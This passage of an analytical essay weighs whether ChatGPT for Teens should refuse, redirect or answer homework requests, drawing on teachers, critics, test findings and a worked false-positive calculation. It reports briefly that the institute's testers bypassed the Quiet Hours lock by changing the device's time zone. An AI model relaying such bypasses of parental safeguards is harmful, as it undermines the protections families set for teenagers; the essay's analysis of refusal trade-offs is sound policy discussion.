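Schwartz's argument is weakest where he concludes from teenagers' behavior that OpenAI should limit homework help, because parents, teachers or the students themselves could set the limit instead.

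Marc Watkins, a lecturer interviewed in the same Michigan Public story, wants parents to talk with their children about using chatbots ethically and responsibly. A conversation can cover every chatbot a teenager uses, which a setting in ChatGPT can't. But it depends on parents knowing that their teenager uses chatbots, and many parents don't know.

Ashley Kannan, who has taught social studies in Oak Park, Illinois, for almost 30 years, noticed that every conversation about AI at the school was about catching students. In *What kids tell chatbots but not you*, Etzioni describes how Kannan recruited nine eighth-graders, who spent a year working out what AI was good for and then briefed more than 60 teachers and parents on the rules they thought were needed. Students may respect rules they helped write. But the nine recruits were probably keener than most students, and Etzioni doesn't say whether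 their classmates copied less afterwards.

Laura Yeager, the Oklahoma principal who liked how ChatGPT handled her request for a study guide, is more suspicious of OpenAI's motives. She told Weldon that teaching students to use AI responsibly is a noble aim, but that the product is also meant to reduce liability and shift some responsibility back to parents and guardians. She thinks it puts a heavy burden on parents and teachers, who have to understand the tool at least as well as teenagers who grew up with such technology.

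Yeager offers no evidence about OpenAI's motives, and a feature designed to protect a company could still help students. Her point about the burden on families is stronger, because Study Hours works only if somebody sets it up, and a parent who has done so may believe the problem is solved. A limit that OpenAI applied to every teen account would place less responsibility on families, so Yeager's complaint supports making the product stricter.

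Refusing homework requests more firmly would also give OpenAI more control over how teenagers learn, and some critics don't trust the company with that control. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports that Meetali Jain, executive director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said OpenAI could not be held to its word if it policed itself. In Northeastern University's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens. What do teachers think?*, Annika Marie Schoene, who researches AI safety in health at the university, said that outsiders can't verify much of what AI companies say about improving critical thinking, and that the companies have no duty to report results.

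Their objection is a stronger argument for outside testing than against a limit. The Youth AI Safety Institute has shown that such testing is possible. However, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out that the institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The funding evidently didn't lead to a favorable review for OpenAI.

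### Whether a ban would be better

In July 2026, OpenAI compared keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet or search engines until they turned 18. The comparison is weak for homework, because a search engine could lead a student to an essay on *The Crucible* but couldn't write a new one to fit the teacher's question. Even if the comparison is a good argument against a ban, it isn't an argument against letting teenagers use a chatbot that won't finish their assignments.

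Some critics want teenagers off ChatGPT. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told NPR that the institute was recommending that teens not use ChatGPT. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that "AI is not ready for children yet". They are mainly concerned about teenagers in crisis and chatbots that talk like friends. Someone could think these concerns justify keeping teenagers off ChatGPT and still agree with Schwartz that, for homework alone, guided help is better than none.

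Siegel told Fried that parents should find other ways to get their children help with homework, and that "we just can't outsource taking care of our kids" to such an early product. That advice is reasonable for families with someone to ask, but not for Schwartz's student, who has no one to ask at 10:30 at night.

Mark Casto, who teaches chemistry at a Massachusetts high school, doubts that banning AI works. He told Northeastern University that students who can't use AI in class will use it at home, so teachers should train them to use it well. His own students use Google's Gemini to come up with research topics, which they must then check and adjust.

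### Students who go elsewhere

Yeager thinks a limit in one product won't stop much copying. "There are many AI programs out there," she told Weldon, and teenagers who want to plagiarise or take shortcuts will find a way. She seems to be right about determined students, since most students in the Chinese county used AI even though ChatGPT was banned.

But plenty of students aren't determined to get a direct answer. A tired student who has ChatGPT open may accept a hint rather than find another chatbot and upload the worksheet again. A limit can help that student even if it does nothing for one who already has other chatbots on their phone. How much a limit helps overall depends heavily on how many students are of each kind, and nobody has measured that.

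A teenager who switches to another chatbot or opens an adult account also loses the teen version's limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders. A strict homework policy could therefore make some teenagers less safe.

### Honest requests and mistaken refusals

Many homework requests are not attempts to avoid the work. Meredith's examples of good uses of a chatbot include finding gaps in an outline, comparing competing arguments and proofreading a draft. OpenAI gives the example of a teen studying for a test who wants to check their understanding.

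A chatbot can usually check a student's work without doing it for them, by confirming a correct answer or asking to see the working behind a wrong one. Students could abuse this on multiple-choice questions, where three wrong guesses out of four options reveal the answer, but guessing helps little with an equation or an essay.

Other requests are harder to judge. A student might want a model essay on a different book to see how one is structured, or a father might need the solution before he can explain it to his daughter. ChatGPT wouldn't write the study guide Yeager requested for *Of Mice and Men*, yet OpenAI's starter prompts for teenagers include turning notes into a study guide. It may matter whether the student brings notes, but students can hardly be expected to know that.

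Any system that guesses intent will sometimes be wrong, and even a fairly accurate one can flag many honest questions. Suppose students send 1,000 messages about homework, and 300 are attempts to get an assignment done for them. The institute saw the homework reminder in 91% of its runs. If the system catches these attempts at the same rate, it flags 273 of the 300. If it also flags 10% of the 700 honest messages, a rate invented for this example, it flags another 70, so about one in five flagged messages is honest. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages were attempts to avoid the work, about half of the flagged messages would be honest at the same rates.

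These mistakes matter little if the student sees a reminder and can dismiss it, but much more if ChatGPT refuses, because an honest student then loses the help. OpenAI hasn't published how often the reminder appears by mistake. Until it does, the risk of refusing honest students is a better reason to let students override the system than the one OpenAI gives, which is agency.

### How much choice a teenager should have

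OpenAI says that "Show me the answer" gives teens agency over how they learn. Torney and Radesky object that this choice puts the responsibility on "developing learners", who may not yet be good at judging what will help them. Research on students using geometry software supports their objection, since the students who most needed help were often poor judges of how much to take.

In OpenAI's *Ensuring AI use in education leads to opportunity* (2026), agency also includes the ability to learn, which students need to build. A student who freely chooses to take the answer every night builds very little of that ability.

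A 17-year-old has a better claim to choose than a 13-year-old. The 17-year-old will probably have the adult version within a year, and it would be strange to go from strict limits to none on their eighteenth birthday. OpenAI could loosen the limits in stages, such as by letting older teens override a refusal. The institute found no difference between the ages in any of its tests, so OpenAI doesn't seem to do this now. The much higher completion rate on the 17-year-old's account may reflect how the testers turned on Study Mode.

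But age is a poor measure of what someone knows. A 17-year-old starting calculus is as much a beginner as a 13-year-old starting algebra, and research on worked examples suggests matching help to the student's skill in the subject. Age seems more useful for deciding who should control the settings than for deciding how much help a student needs with a particular equation.

The two sides disagree most directly over Study Hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants the hours to be binding and the option to see the answer removed, while OpenAI prefers flexibility.

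Respect for teenagers' choices can also support a lock. Teens can set Study Hours for themselves, and a student who does so at four o'clock may be trying not to copy answers at nine. A setting that is easy to escape is no use for that. OpenAI could let teens choose a binding version, which would be consistent with its own reasoning. A binding version set by a parent is harder to defend as the teenager's choice, though parents make many such decisions for a 13-year-old.

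The lock would also have to work. Quiet Hours is supposed to block access completely, but the institute found that a teenager could bypass it by changing their device's time zone.

### Homework that may not be worth protecting

Yeager said that she wouldn't use ChatGPT for Teens if she were still teaching. "Worksheets don't teach. Teachers do," she told Weldon. She meant that no tool can replace a skilled teacher who explains a difficult idea aloud, and that students need to see that they can do hard things without a computer program. She also cited test scores showing that students struggle with critical reading and writing.

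Annie, the Alabama student who used Study Mode for Spanish, sees the chatbot as a way to learn the basics, which she thinks people need before they can form their own ideas about a subject. Her view is compatible with Yeager's, because Yeager is describing what should happen in a lesson, while Annie is practising at home with nobody to talk to.

Taken literally, though, Yeager's remark weakens the case for a chatbot withholding homework answers. If a worksheet teaches nothing, a student who copies the answers loses nothing except perhaps the habit of following instructions, and refusing to help would only waste the student's time.

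Some homework surely doesn't help students learn, but a chatbot can't easily tell which. Twenty similar equations may be tedious for a student who has mastered them but valuable for one who still forgets to multiply the second term. The Chinese records suggest that homework as a whole was worth doing, because exam scores fell among students who finished it too quickly. Teachers are better placed than OpenAI to drop the worksheets that don't help.

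Teachers can also make copying less useful. Sarah Rothschild, who teaches high school and college students in Maryland, told Northeastern University that she has seen students use AI to write essays, discussion posts and even replies to each other's posts. She now sets more exercises in class and asks to see several drafts. She has "deep skepticism" about ChatGPT for Teens and sees limited use for AI, especially in the humanities.

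Her approach works whichever chatbot a student uses and doesn't need a company's cooperation. But it takes up lesson time, and a student can ask a chatbot for three drafts as easily as for one. It also protects grades better than it protects learning. Students who know that only classwork counts may copy their practice problems anyway, then find out in class that they can't do them.

### Four policies

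People often talk about "refusing" homework requests as if there were only two options. At least four are possible:

| Policy | What happens when a student asks for a worksheet's answers | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The chatbot explains and gives hints but never the finished answers, however often the student asks | Few students switch to another chatbot, the system rarely mistakes honest requests, and stuck students can ask a person |
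| Redirect, with an override | The chatbot suggests guided help but gives the answers if the student insists | Many students accept the suggestion, and those who override it usually have a good reason |
| Answer after an attempt | The chatbot gives a full solution once the student has shown real work | The chatbot can recognise a real attempt, and students learn from the solution afterwards |
| Answer freely | The chatbot gives the answers at once | Students would copy from elsewhere anyway, or the homework has little value as practice |

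ChatGPT for Teens redirects homework requests but lets students override this, both in regular chats and in Study Mode, where they can choose "Show me the answer". The institute's proposals would make Study Mode refuse to give answers and keep students in it during Study Hours. Students could still get answers from regular ChatGPT outside those hours, so even the critics who think OpenAI withholds too little are not asking for refusal all day. However, they want teenagers off the product entirely until it is safer.

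Schwartz's argument applies better to a policy of refusing homework requests, or of answering only after the student makes an attempt, than to OpenAI's present policy. Teenagers can turn off OpenAI's restriction with a button, so they don't need to find a way around it.

Of the four approaches, researchers have properly compared only refusing and answering freely, in the Turkish experiment. Refusing did better, but the experiment took place in a supervised classroom, the setting most favourable to it. At home, refusing could do worse than redirecting if it drives away students who would have accepted a hint.

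Giving answers after a student has attempted the problem best addresses the objections about honest requests. A student who wants finished work checked has already made an attempt, and one who is stuck at night can get a full solution by showing what they tried. This approach also relies less on guessing the student's intent, because the chatbot can look at their work.

If a chatbot requires an attempt before it helps, students can easily fake one. A student can type a random number, or get a wrong line of algebra from another chatbot. Asking students to show their working would stop only the laziest fakes. For an essay, the chatbot could require a paragraph and then comment on it, but writing the rest for the student would defeat the purpose.

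The case for answering freely is strongest when students don't have to hand in an answer, as with the textbook reading in the Berlin experiment. OpenAI could set different policies for different work, so that ChatGPT explains a chapter freely but asks students to attempt a problem set first. ChatGPT would then need to recognise the kind of task, which is probably easier than recognising a student's motives.
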